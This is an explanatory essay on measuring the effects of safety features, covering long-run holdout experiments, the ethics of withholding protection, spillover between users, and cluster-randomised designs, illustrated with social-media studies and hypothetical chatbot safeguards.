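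A company can work out whether a test that blocks launches is worth using without knowing exactly how many people each bad launch hurts. Suppose that 1 update in 20 is harmful, and that the test flags 80% of the harmful updates and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, it stops 4 of the 5 harmful ones and delays 9 or 10 harmless ones. Most of the blocked launches are false alarms, but the chance that a launched update is harmful falls from 5% to about 1.2%. The test is worth using if a harmful launch is more than about two and a half times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That condition is easily met for a product with hundreds of millions of users, provided that the test still catches 80% of harmful updates after developers have spent a year training models to pass it.

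## Long-run holdouts for harms that take time

To show that a crisis feature prevents suicide attempts, a company has to compare people who have the feature with people who don't, for long enough that attempts would occur. Most A/B tests are too short for that. Experiments on online platforms typically last three days to three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. To measure slower effects, companies keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group that goes without a change after everyone else has received it.

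### How companies build a holdout

Suppose the chatbot company randomly selects 2% of its users before it launches the crisis feature. It withholds the feature from them for a year and gives it to the other 98%. At the end of the year, it compares the rates of suicide attempts among everyone originally assigned to each group, including people who have stopped using the product. This is an ordinary randomised experiment, apart from its length and uneven split.

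The length of a holdout matters because many effects grow as users adapt. According to a workshop summarised by Sigerson and colleagues, a change in how a social media company ranks posts can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve from zero, a test would measure a little over a quarter of it after two weeks, about 88% after three months and about 98% after six months. Other effects fade, as when Pinterest tested a feature called badging for more than a year and the feature's effect on daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%.

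Pinterest's test was a single-feature holdout, in which the groups differ by one change. A cumulative holdout group receives none of the changes that a team or company launches over some period. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes such a group at Facebook, which runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps some users out of all of them. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) explain that platforms also use holdouts to judge teams, typically against 6- to 12-month goals.

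Cumulative holdouts are useful because the results of separate tests may not add up. Suppose three safety features each prevent 20% of a harm when tested alone. If they work independently, together they prevent 49% (1 − 0.8³). If they all protect the same people, together they may prevent no more than 20%. A cumulative holdout measures the combined effect directly, but it doesn't show which feature to keep.

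Platforms that remove content can use a much shorter design. They pick a random sample of posts that break the rules, wait a few days before removing them, and compare their views with those of similar posts they removed immediately. The difference is the exposure that prompt removal prevents. Any user may come across a delayed post, so no fixed group of people goes without protection. For the same reason, platforms can't use this design to learn how months of exposure affect people.

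### Separating what users have learned

A long holdout mixes the immediate effect of an intervention with the effect of what users have learned from earlier exposure. A user who has seen crisis messages for six months may benefit from the message they see today, and may also have learned to treat the chatbot differently. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how Google separated the two effects when it studied whether people learn to ignore the ads on its search page.

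Let Y(h, c) be the average outcome for users whose past product was h and whose current product is c. If A is the old product and B the new one, a long A/B test measures

Y(B, B) − Y(A, A) = [Y(B, B) − Y(A, B)] + [Y(A, B) − Y(A, A)]

The difference Y(B, B) − Y(A, B) is the learned effect, because both groups use B today and only one has used it before. The difference Y(A, B) − Y(A, A) is the immediate effect of switching an inexperienced user to B. At Google, the learned effect was often much smaller than the immediate effect, which drifted with the season and other system updates. Even a small drift could hide the learned effect, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for the drift with a statistical model.

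Instead, after months of the A/B test, they gave both groups the same product and kept measuring. This post-period removes the immediate effect of the product difference, so any remaining difference between the groups comes from what they experienced during the test. They also gave both groups the same product before the test, to check that the randomisation had worked.

A post-period alone gives researchers no results until the test is over, so Google added another experiment. Each day it drew a new sample of users from a large pool that normally received A and gave them B for that day only. Comparing these users with the group that had B throughout gives Y(B, B) − Y(A, B) while the test is still running. Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in the browser, so it called this the cookie-cookie-day comparison.

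In ten studies that changed the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google responded by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years. A short test might have supported the opposite decision, because more ads bring in more money at first. All ten studies measured clicks on ads, and a typical study took about three months.

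The chatbot company could adapt the post-period by switching the crisis feature on for the holdout at the end of the year and continuing to compare the groups. Everyone would then have the feature's protection, so if the original users still triggered the classifier 15% less often, their past experience with it must have changed what they wrote. They might have recovered or learned to hide their distress, and the company would need hospital records or interviews to find out which. It would also have to measure quickly, because the feature would start to change what the former holdout users wrote too.

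### What the published holdouts measured

Most public evidence on long holdouts of protective features comes from social media and video platforms. Cunningham and colleagues, and later Sigerson and colleagues, collected results from Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Another Facebook study became public when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents, which TIME reported on in *Why Some People See More Disturbing Content on Facebook Than Others* (2021).

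| Experiment | What the held-out users lacked | Result | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's minimal integrity holdout | Several measures of content quality in the ranking of their feed | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month, overall activity lower after two years | Engagement |
| Facebook's 2019 study of "bad experiences" | Demotion of posts that probably broke the rules or came close | Protections had "minimal impact" on some of the most severe harms | Exposure to bad content |
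| YouTube's demotion of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | The demotion | Demotion lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks and raised it after three months | Engagement |
| Twitter's chronological group, kept since 2016 | The ranked timeline | About 38% fewer impressions a day, with an 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" ones | Engagement and exposure |

None of these outcomes measures injury, death or wellbeing. Impressions count how often posts appear on users' screens, so they measure engagement, and an impression of an abusive post is at most a step towards harm.

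The minimal integrity holdout still provides evidence about how protection affects activity. Its largest effects came from removing the measures against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to carry advertising. These measures appeared to reduce activity on Facebook after a month but to increase it after two years. The effect of YouTube's demotion changed in a similar way over three months. Facebook also found that sending people only the most relevant notifications initially reduced the time they spent on Facebook but had increased it after a year.

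One explanation is that people slowly lose interest in a feed full of clickbait. Another is that Facebook kept improving its quality measures, so the users who had them received more protection in the second year than in the first month. A post-period would have helped separate these explanations. There is also little public evidence. The two-year result comes from Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, and YouTube's comes from a book by John Doerr that quotes one of the company's engineers. Participants in the later workshop thought that published accounts overstate how common such reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story.

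The 2019 study is closer to safety. Facebook's Civic Integrity team rolled back demotions for roughly 2% of users. Every day, 11% of these users saw something the team classed as disturbing, 39% saw something that could be considered hateful and 32% saw borderline nudity. To estimate the effect of the demotions, the team had to compare these percentages with exposure among users who still had the demotions, and for some severe harms it found little difference.

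The team attributed this to Facebook having almost no ranking measures aimed at such content. Demotion mostly affected clickbait, ad farms and misinformation, which fits the minimal integrity holdout. The result is therefore good evidence that Facebook's demotions failed to cover some severe harms, but very weak evidence about whether demotion would work against those harms if Facebook tried it. A spokesperson told TIME that the study concerned only demotions, so it provides no evidence about removing posts.

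The study's definition of a bad experience was also crude, as the team acknowledged. A user qualified if one piece of bad content appeared once on their screen. Someone who saw a single hateful post counted the same as someone who saw two hundred, so a protection that cut the second person's exposure to ten posts would not have changed the measure. Facebook's public reports instead use prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content, which was about 0.05% for hate speech in the second quarter of 2021. Violating content can still reach many people when its prevalence is small. If someone views 500 posts a day and each has an independent 0.05% chance of containing hate speech, the chance of seeing at least one hateful post is 22%. The 39% figure used a different definition in a different year, so the two can't be reconciled exactly.

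Twitter's result also depends on whether abuse is measured as a share of posts or as a count. Cunningham and colleagues treat the 8% difference as a higher share of abusive posts among those the chronological group saw. That group also saw 38% fewer posts, so its members saw about a third fewer abusive posts a day (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67). Whether the ranked timeline protected people therefore depends on whether harm comes from the share of abusive posts or their number. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used the same long-running group in 2022 to study which politicians' posts the ranked timeline amplified. Neither analysis isolates a safety intervention, because Twitter's ranked timeline combined predicted engagement with many other terms, and chronological feeds in such experiments usually keep some quality filters.

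None of these experiments involved a chatbot. The results described earlier, which OpenAI and Anthropic reported for their crisis and agent features, also don't come from a group of users randomly assigned to go without the feature for months. The social media experiments show that long-run holdouts are practical and that a month can be too short, but they don't estimate how much a crisis message or a classifier reduces harm.

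### How a holdout breaks down

The intervention rarely stays the same over a year or two. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies often keep adding changes to the treated group, so the final comparison reflects a series of interventions. They suggest defining a user's outcome by the full sequence of treatments, Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_t), and stating which two sequences the study compares. Systems that learn from data can change even when nobody edits them. If the company retrains a classifier on conversations from both groups, data from each group will influence it. Keeping the data separate avoids this, but the classifier in the experiment may then differ from the one the company would run after a full launch.

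Chatbots change faster than most products because developers replace the underlying model every few months. A holdout from the crisis feature can continue through a replacement if both groups receive the new model, but the new model may handle distress better even without the feature. If the feature prevents 4 attempts per 1,000 flagged users in the first half of the year and only 1 in the second, the average of 2.5 is not the feature's effect with either model. A holdout from safety training is even harder to run, because the company would have to keep some users on an old model, and they would miss every other improvement as well.

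Accounts do not match people one to one. Someone in the holdout may have a second account, which almost certainly has the feature if the holdout is only 2% of users. Suppose that one account in three belongs to a person with two accounts who splits their time equally between them, and that protection is proportional to time. The measured effect is then five-sixths of the true one, and the company needs 44% more users to detect it. People also lose passwords or delete cookies and start again with a new account. If 5% of the held-out users move to a new, treated account each month, only 54% are still without the feature after a year, and those who remain may be unusual in other ways.

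If the crisis feature drives away people in severe distress, the company's logs won't show any harm they suffer later, so the company needs linked hospital records for everyone it assigned to the feature or the holdout. It should also keep assigning new accounts with the same probability, because a holdout drawn only once contains fewer and fewer recent users.

Protected users may also change the experience of people in the holdout, which shrinks the measured difference. Holdouts require engineers to maintain the old version of the product beside the new one, and Sigerson and colleagues report that companies therefore tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes.

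### The dispute over Meta's election experiments

In an emergency, a company may have to change its product for everyone, including the control group. Facebook executives called such short-lived responses "break the glass" measures, according to a Lawfare article on Horwitz's book. The measures included temporary limits on resharing and labels on falsehoods that could endanger lives.

Academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from their usual ranked feeds to mostly chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation.

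Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in the same journal in 2024. They argued that emergency measures Meta introduced around the election had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed during the experiment, so the control group's feed contained less misinformation than usual.

The objection doesn't affect the randomisation, so the experiment still gives a fair estimate of the chronological feed's effect compared with the ranked feed of that autumn. But it can't support a conclusion about Meta's ordinary ranking. In an invented example, untrustworthy sources account for 2% of views in the ranked feed with the emergency measures and 3.4% in the chronological feed, an increase of 70%. If the ranked feed would have shown 3% without the measures, the increase shrinks to 13%. If it would have shown 4%, the chronological feed contains less untrustworthy content than ordinary ranking does. The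 same problem affects the finding on polarisation, because an ordinary ranked feed might have influenced attitudes in ways that the emergency version did not.

Researchers can reduce such disputes by recording the date of every change and which groups received it, then comparing results before and after each date. That works poorly when several measures start together near an election. To know what the usual feed would have done, the researchers would have needed a third group that kept it unchanged, and Meta would have had to withhold its emergency measures from that group during the emergency.

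Emergency measures are easier to test before anyone needs them. An internal Facebook plan, the *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, proposed a one-month trial in most of the countries the company considered most at risk of violence, excluding the United States. It assigned 3% of users to three test conditions, which included limits on how fast and how far people could reshare posts, and 1% to a control group. The trial would measure inflammatory content and misinformation. A reduction in either would help in choosing between measures, but the trial could not show that any of them prevents violence.

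An AI developer would face the same difficulty if a widely reported death led it to lower the threshold of its crisis classifier. If it also lowered the threshold for the holdout group, the year-long experiment would end immediately. Otherwise, the company would have to explain why it had kept those users on the old threshold.

### Whether to withhold protection at all

Under the principle of equipoise, doctors may assign patients to trial arms at random when experts are uncertain which arm will do better. The heart drug trial CAST shows why this matters for protective treatments. Giving a placebo to patients with frequent extra heartbeats could have looked like neglect, but those patients turned out to be safer than the ones given the drugs.

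There is real uncertainty about some parts of the crisis feature, such as the helpline number, but much less about others. It would be very hard to defend a control group in which the model describes suicide methods to people who have said they want to die. A company can give everyone the protections that experts agree on and randomise only what remains in doubt, such as whether the helpline appears immediately or after the model has asked a question. This narrows the estimand from the effect of the whole feature to the effect of the timing.

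Even with equipoise, holdouts raise problems of consent and conflict of interest. Patients in a drug trial consent and have a doctor monitoring them, whereas most people in an A/B test don't know that it exists. A company could ask for consent, as the researchers did in Meta's election experiments, but people in crisis can't easily give meaningful consent, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The company may also benefit from continuing the holdout. Facebook's held-out users were slightly more active in the first month, so a company that cared mainly about this quarter's figures would have a reason to keep calling the evidence for a protection uncertain. An outside board that decides whether the uncertainty is genuine would reduce that temptation.

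Choosing a holdout at random also spreads the burden less equally than it seems to. According to the documents that TIME reported, people with weaker digital skills see more graphic violence and borderline nudity on Facebook and are less able to use the controls that would hide it. Withholding a protection therefore harms them more than it harms a confident user who can block an account. Excluding them from the holdout would avoid that harm, but the company would then have no estimate of the protection's effect on the people who may need it most.

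Researchers can estimate in advance how many preventable harms will occur in a holdout. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users a year, a feature prevents a fifth of cases, and the product has a billion users. A trial with equal arms would need 35 million people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the control arm would have about 71 harms that the feature would have prevented. A 2% holdout, which compares 20 million people with the other 980 million, has the same chance of detecting the effect. The holdout group would have about 200 cases instead of 160, or 40 preventable harms.

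Those 40 cases have to be weighed against the risk of not knowing whether the feature prevents harm or causes it. At full scale, it would prevent 2,000 cases a year if it works as hoped, but cause 2,000 a year if it backfires by the same proportion, and without a control group nobody may notice. Readers who think a backfire is nearly impossible will consider 40 preventable harms too many, while those who remember CAST may think them justified, as long as the company will actually withdraw the feature if the result is bad.

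A holdout too small to measure an intervention's effect has no benefit to justify its harm, however few people it includes. Suppose the crisis feature company held out 1% of its ten million users for 90 days. It should expect about 2 preventable suicide attempts among those 100,000 people, but the group's total would typically vary by about 10 in either direction by chance. The company would leave people unprotected and learn almost nothing about the feature's effect on suicide attempts.

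Stopping rules limit the damage when a protection works better than expected. If the feature in the billion-user example prevented half of the harm, the holdout would have about 17 cases a month, compared with the 8 expected from the treated group's rate. The difference would be large enough to detect after roughly two months (somewhat later if the company checks repeatedly and corrects for it). By then about 17 people would have suffered preventable harm, instead of 100 over a full year. Before the experiment starts, the company should decide who sees the data, how often, how much more harm in the holdout would lead it to end the experiment, and how much less would lead it to withdraw the feature from everyone else. It can reasonably require weaker evidence to withdraw the feature than to end the holdout, since 98% of users have the feature.

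Such stopping rules depend on outcomes that arrive quickly. If hospital records take three months to appear, a two-month stopping point becomes five months. If a harm takes a year to develop, more people will already be developing it when the first cases become visible. The company then has to base its decision to stop on early signs, such as a rise in conversations that clinicians judge dangerous.

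A staggered rollout avoids a long period without protection. The company randomly divides its users into ten groups and switches the feature on for one more group each week, comparing users who have it with those still waiting. Everyone has it by the tenth week, after an average wait of four and a half weeks. If the effect is immediate and constant, this provides about 73% as much information as an equal split that lasts nine weeks, for the same total amount of withholding. But only a tenth of users get the feature in its first week, when it is most likely to contain a serious mistake. Companies often launch in stages anyway, so randomizing the order may take little extra work. The comparison ends once the last group has the feature, however, so it can't show what the feature does after a year.

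Under Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, a policy page last updated in March 2026, the company leaves a small sample of content that breaks its rules in place for up to seven days, then enforces the rules as usual. It never delays enforcement against the most severe violations, such as child exploitative imagery. Meta says it needs these holdouts to measure how much its enforcement reduces the prevalence of bad content.

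Although seven days is a short time for a user, it can be a long time for a post. If a post collects most of its views in its first few days, a week's delay withholds nearly all of the benefit of removing it. This makes the measurement informative, but the people who see the post get little from its eventual removal. Because of the exemption, Meta can't use this method to find out how much exposure its fastest removals prevent, though few people would want it to, since the harm of such images is not in doubt.

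An AI developer could copy parts of this rule. It might wait a few days before banning a random sample of accounts that send spam, but never delay action against an account that seeks help with a weapon. Even an hour's delay defeats the purpose of a crisis message, so there the developer would have to compare versions of the message, stagger its launch, or keep a true holdout group that doesn't receive it. Only a comparison that lasts for months can detect dependence or isolation that builds up slowly. If the company is unwilling to leave anyone without the feature, it can compare two versions over that period.

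## When protecting one user changes the harm to another

A holdout shows what would have happened without a protection only if protecting everyone else leaves the held-out users' risk unchanged. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. Number the users from 1 to N, and let z be 1 for a protected user and 0 for an unprotected one. The notation Y(1) and Y(0) relies on this assumption, that user i's outcome depends only on user i's own assignment:

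Y_i(z₁, z₂, …, z_N) = Y_i(z_i)

If protecting one user can change the harm to another, each user has a potential outcome for every way of assigning protection across the whole population. With only ten users, each one has more than a thousand potential outcomes.

AI systems can badly violate the assumption that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which other users get the intervention. Suppose students use an image generator to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and the developer adds a filter to a random half of accounts. Whether a student becomes a victim depends on whether her classmates' accounts have the filter, not on whether hers does, and she may not have an account at all. A test that counted victims among users would therefore find about equal numbers in both groups, even if the filter had halved the total number of victims.

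A model's output can also harm people other than its user. A user might forward bad medical advice to a family group, or a fraudster might send a well-written message to thousands of strangers. A coding agent that deletes a shared database harms colleagues whose own agents are tightly restricted. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers, between people who know each other, from competitive ones, between rivals in a market. Users in crisis compete in this sense if they need the same helpline. Companies also often retrain their models on data from both arms of an experiment, so the treatment given to some users can affect others they have never had contact with.

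### What a 50/50 test misses

In an invented case, 10 in 10,000 chatbot users a year come to serious harm from bad health advice. Some get the advice from the chatbot and some from friends who pass on its replies. A new safeguard lowers a user's own rate by 2 per 10,000, and by up to 4 more as the user's contacts are protected. If z is the user's own assignment and c is the share of contacts with the safeguard, the rate per 10,000 is

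10 − 2z − 4c

The company gives the safeguard to a random half of its users, so on average half of everyone's contacts have it. The rate is 6 harms per 10,000 users in the treatment arm and 8 in the control arm, so the company concludes that the safeguard prevents 2. Full rollout would lower the rate from 10 to 4, preventing 6. The randomisation worked properly, but the safeguard also protected control users whose contacts had it.

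Changing the size of the arms doesn't help. With a 2% holdout, almost all contacts have the safeguard, and the rates are about 4.1 and 6.1, so the difference is still 2.

Interference can also make a harmful feature look good. Suppose a crisis feature prevents 2 harms per 10,000 among the users who have it, but the extra calls it prompts lengthen the helpline's queue, which causes 3 more harms per 10,000 in both arms. If the rate was 10 per 10,000 before the test, it rises to 11 in the treatment arm and 13 in the control arm. The test shows a benefit of 2 per 10,000, although both groups are worse off than before.

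*Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014) describes the same problem in Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered housing vouchers to families in poor neighbourhoods. Families who left may have taken social support away from those who stayed. The usual comparison gives the vouchers' effect on the recipients minus the effect of the departures on everyone else. This difference can be positive even when both effects are harmful.

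A significant difference between the arms of an ordinary test is still evidence that the intervention affected someone, because an intervention that affects nobody has no effects to spill over. But finding no difference is not evidence that the intervention did nothing, as the image filter shows.

### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

Vaccine researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others. In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects for populations in which only some people receive a treatment. Let Y(z, c) be the average rate of harm among users with assignment z when a share c of the population is protected, and let Y(c) be the average rate among all users at the same c.

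| Effect | Comparison | Invented case, half protected | Invented case, all protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(0, c) − Y(1, c) | 2 | 2 |
| Indirect | Y(0, 0) − Y(0, c) | 2 | 4 |
| Total | Y(0, 0) − Y(1, c) | 4 | 6 |
| Overall | Y(0) − Y(c) | 3 | 6 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, which is what a protected user gains compared with a world where nobody is protected. The overall effect averages over protected and unprotected people. A 50/50 test estimates the direct effect, not the overall effect of protecting everyone.

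Hudgens and Halloran illustrated the definitions with a hypothetical trial based on data from a cholera vaccine study. Two areas vaccinated 50% of people and three vaccinated 30%. Among the unvaccinated, there were about 5.9 cases per 1,000 people a year at the lower coverage and 3.1 at the higher, an indirect effect of 2.8. The direct effect fell from 3.6 to 1.3 at the higher coverage, because people without the vaccine were already better protected. In the invented chatbot case the direct effect stays at 2, but a real safeguard could behave like the cholera vaccine. A company that tested it late, when most users already had it, might find little difference between users with and without it, and remove something that was protecting everyone. With only five areas, such estimates are imprecise. The variance that VanderWeele and colleagues report for the indirect effect implies a 95% confidence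 interval from about −0.6 to 6.2.

Large indirect effects seem to occur. The United Kingdom introduced a vaccine against meningitis C in November 1999 and vaccinated about 75% of children and adolescents. Among those who remained unvaccinated, the rate of disease fell from 4.08 per 100,000 in 1998–99 to 1.36 in 2001–02, a drop of 67%. This compares rates before and after the vaccine was introduced, so a natural decline in the disease could account for part of the drop.

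Some vaccine trials measure the indirect effect on people who never joined. *Estimands and Inference in Cluster-Randomized Vaccine Trials* (2019) describes how researchers randomise whole communities, then compare the people who declined to take part across those communities. These people have no chance of getting the vaccine, so any effect on them must come from other people being vaccinated. They resemble the classmates in the image generator example, who can be harmed by a product they don't use.

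The comparison is fair only if the treatment doesn't affect who takes part. That assumption is reasonable in a vaccine trial where nobody knows which communities got the vaccine. But a safeguard that drives users away would add those people to the non-users only in treated communities. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting harm to everyone in each community, which measures the overall effect.

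### Describing what each user is exposed to

*Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) shows how to study interference without a separate potential outcome for every possible assignment. The researcher chooses an exposure mapping, a rule that uses everyone's assignments and a user's position in the network to give that user one of a few exposures. For the health advice safeguard, there might be four, depending on whether the user is protected and whether most of the user's contacts are. The method requires that any two assignments that give a user the same exposure also give that user the same outcome.

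Random assignment doesn't give everyone the same chance of having a protected contact. In a 50/50 test, a user with one contact has a 50% chance of having at least one protected contact, and a user with ten has a 99.9% chance. The people with no protected contacts will therefore mostly be people with few contacts. If they are at greater risk anyway, a simple comparison will overstate the benefit of having protected contacts. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes this problem.

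The company ran the lottery, so it can calculate each user's probability of each exposure, by simulating the lottery many times if necessary. It then weights each user by the inverse of that probability. If π_i(d) is user i's probability of exposure d, the estimated average outcome under d is

(1/N) × sum of Y_i / π_i(d) over the users who had exposure d

This removes the bias but can add a lot of noise. A user with ten contacts has about a 1 in 1,000 chance that none of them is protected. A user with no protected contacts would then count as about 1,000 people.

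The estimate also depends on the mapping being accurate. Researchers usually assume that exposure depends only on a person's immediate neighbourhood in the network, which *Design-based Estimation and Inference on Quantile Exposure Effect under General Interference* (2026) describes as standard. This assumption fits advice passed between friends better than a fake video that reaches a million strangers.

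### Randomising groups instead of users

In cluster randomisation, the company gives the same assignment to everyone in a group of people who affect one another. If all of a user's contacts are in the user's own cluster, the rates in the invented case are 10 in untreated clusters and 4 in treated ones, and the trial measures the full effect of 6. If only half of the contacts are in the user's cluster and the rest are split equally between treated and untreated clusters, the rates are 9 in untreated clusters and 5 in treated ones, and the trial measures an effect of 4.

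People in the same cluster tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent user would. The design effect is the factor by which this raises the required sample. For clusters of m users it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a cluster, from 0 for no more similar than chance to 1 for identical. With 100 users per cluster and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so the trial needs about three times as many users.

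Clustering can still reduce the number of users a trial needs when spillovers are large. An ordinary test needs about 274,000 users per arm to detect the difference between 8 and 6. A cluster trial needs about 30,500 per arm to detect the difference between 10 and 4, which the design effect raises to 91,000. Clustering triples the required sample, but the effect is three times as large, which cuts the sample by a factor of nine. If there were no spillovers, clustering would triple the sample with no benefit to the company.

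A ρ of 0.02 is also high for a rare harm. If the average risk is r and clusters typically differ from it by v times r, ρ is roughly v²r. With an average risk of 10 per 10,000 and v = 1, ρ is only 0.001, and the design effect for clusters of 100 is 1.1. For ρ to reach 0.02, the harm would have to be concentrated in a small share of clusters, which could happen with harms that come in outbreaks, such as fake images spreading through one school.

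Social platforms can build clusters from what users do. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video platform Kuaishou combines follows, comments, likes, shares and messages into one network. An algorithm then looks for groups whose members have many ties to each other and few to outsiders. Without limits, it tends to produce some enormous groups, so the company penalises size and splits any group above a cap, typically 0.1% to 1% of all users. Min and colleagues report that randomising these groups greatly reduced spillover in tests of sharing features and gave more accurate results than randomising single users. But nobody knows the true effect of a full rollout in such a test, so the evidence that the two designs give different results is stronger than the evidence that the clustered result is right.

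### Which groups would suit a chatbot

A chatbot company has no comparable network. Most conversations are between one person and a machine, and users pass on harmful replies outside the product, by email, messaging app or speech. Surveying people about their contacts is a poor substitute because a complete map of a network is difficult and expensive to collect, according to *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference*. Even a complete map of friendships among users would leave out the strangers a fraudster writes to.

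Groups that exist outside the product may work better. For fake images of classmates, the natural cluster is the school, since the person who makes the image and the person in it often attend the same one. Researchers could count victims from school or police reports, whether or not the victims use the product. But many students have personal accounts that aren't linked to a school, so the company might have to assign the filter to every account in a district. For coding agents, the workplace is a better choice, because the business account already lists its members and much of the damage falls on systems they share. Employers would have to accept a randomly chosen setting, though, and those who agree may be more careful than most.

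Countries contain many more of the relevant contacts, along with the helplines and news media that people share, but there are few countries to randomize. As a cluster grows, its effective sample size approaches 1/ρ independent users and never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.001, 100 countries are equivalent to at most 100,000 independent users, even if the chatbot has a billion. That would be enough for the invented case, which needs 61,000. With ρ = 0.02, the maximum falls to 5,000, which is far too few. A new law or a change in how one large country records deaths could also shift the result for a whole arm.

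### Varying coverage and switching over time

A cluster trial that treats everyone or no one in each cluster can't separate the direct effect from the indirect one. Researchers can separate them by randomising twice, first assigning each cluster a level of coverage, say 25% or 75%, and then randomly choosing which of its users to protect. In the invented case, unprotected users suffer 9 harms per 10,000 in clusters with 25% coverage and 7 in clusters with 75%. Raising coverage by 50 percentage points prevents 2 harms per 10,000 among unprotected users, so if the effect is linear, the full indirect effect is 4.

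Harm may not fall in a straight line as coverage rises. One student with an unfiltered image generator can supply images to a whole school, so a filter might do little until it covers nearly every account. The company could avoid extrapolating by including clusters with 0% and 100% coverage, but it would then have fewer clusters at each level.

In a switchback design, the company turns the safeguard on and off for a whole region over time, in a random order. Everyone in the region has the same version at any given time, so protected users can't affect unprotected ones there within a period. But the effects of one period can carry over into the next. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who sees a recommendation from one algorithm and buys the product after the company has switched to another.

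Carryover can be severe for harmful content. If 30% of the harm in any week comes from content that people made the week before, and the safeguard alternates weekly, the harm rate is 5.8 in the weeks with it and 8.2 in the weeks without, so the measured difference is 2.4 instead of 6. Switching every four weeks and ignoring the first week of each period would recover the right answer but discard a quarter of the data. No such schedule works for dependence that builds up over a year, and each time the safeguard is switched off, an entire region loses protection at once. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adds the practical objection that switchbacks expose a large share of a product's traffic to an untested change, if only briefly.

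### Checking whether interference matters

All these designs take extra resources, so a company should first check whether it needs them. It can run a mixed experiment, which randomises individual users in one part of the population and clusters of users in another. If users don't affect each other, both parts should give the same estimate, apart from chance differences. In the invented case the estimates are 2 and 6, and with about 274,000 users in each of the four arms, the company has an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

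Facebook has run mixed experiments with both social-network and geographic clusters. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reports that the geographic experiment measured effects that only cluster randomisation could reveal. It adds that many product changes at Facebook probably don't need such a design, because any interference is weak compared with the direct effect. The same is likely true of many chatbot features, such as a reminder to take a break. Safeguards against fraud or abusive images are more likely to need cluster randomisation, since much of their purpose is to protect people other than the user.

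During a gradual launch, the company can check for spillover with fewer resources by tracking harm in the control arm. In the invented case, the rate among unprotected users falls from 9.6 to 8 as coverage rises from 10% to 50%. A general decline in the harm would produce the same pattern, so the company should raise coverage in different regions on different dates to tell the two apart.

### A trial of anti-hate messages in Nigeria

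The largest randomised trial of hate speech prevention used several of these methods on X (formerly Twitter). In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) analysed 73,136 Nigerian users who had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts that a language model classed as ethnic hate. For 20 weeks from November 2023, users in the treatment arm could receive a 42-second video advertisement in which Nigerian celebrities asked people to stop posting hate towards other ethnic groups. The intervention was a message to users, but the same design could be used to test a change to an AI system.

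The researchers sorted participants into 4,253 clusters of people who often mentioned or reposted one another, and randomly assigned each cluster to treatment or control with equal probability. They then flipped each person's assignment with a probability of 18%, so about 82% of people in a treated cluster were eligible for the video, compared with 18% in a control cluster. Some treated users were therefore in mostly untreated clusters, and some untreated users were in mostly treated ones, which let the researchers study direct and indirect effects separately. They also took down and reposted an advertisement whenever a user interacted with it, so that likes and reposts wouldn't spread it to the control arm.

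The intention-to-treat effect was a 2.5% reduction in hate posts. X delivered the video to only 45.8% of the treatment arm, and adjusting for this gives a 5.5% reduction among the users it reached. The larger figure is valid only if the campaign had no effect on people in the treatment arm who never received the video.

Total posting fell by 4.6%, so the campaign may have made people post less of everything instead of changing how they spoke about other groups. Hate fell by 3.2% among the half of users whose earlier posts had contained less of it. Among the other half, the estimated reduction was 1.9% and not statistically significant. These results don't prove that the two halves responded differently, but they give little evidence that the campaign reduced hate among the people who post the most of it.

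Jahani and colleagues also estimate that about 75% of the reduction persisted from May to August 2024. Their method relates each user's change in posting after the campaign to that user's change during it. People who cut back for any reason, such as a new job, often keep posting less. The method could therefore show persistence even if the effect of the videos had faded, so the 75% estimate is less reliable than the estimated reduction during the campaign.

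To check whether treatment affected untreated people within the trial, the researchers compared two groups of untreated users. In one group, at least 70% of each user's ties to other participants were to treated people. In the other, at least 70% were to untreated people. They found no difference between the groups. This is weak evidence against spillovers, because only 3.39% of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to other participants, and about 78% of the accounts a user reposted in one month were not among those they reposted the next. These loose ties also make it more plausible that participants didn't affect each other, which the trial's estimate of the direct effect assumes.

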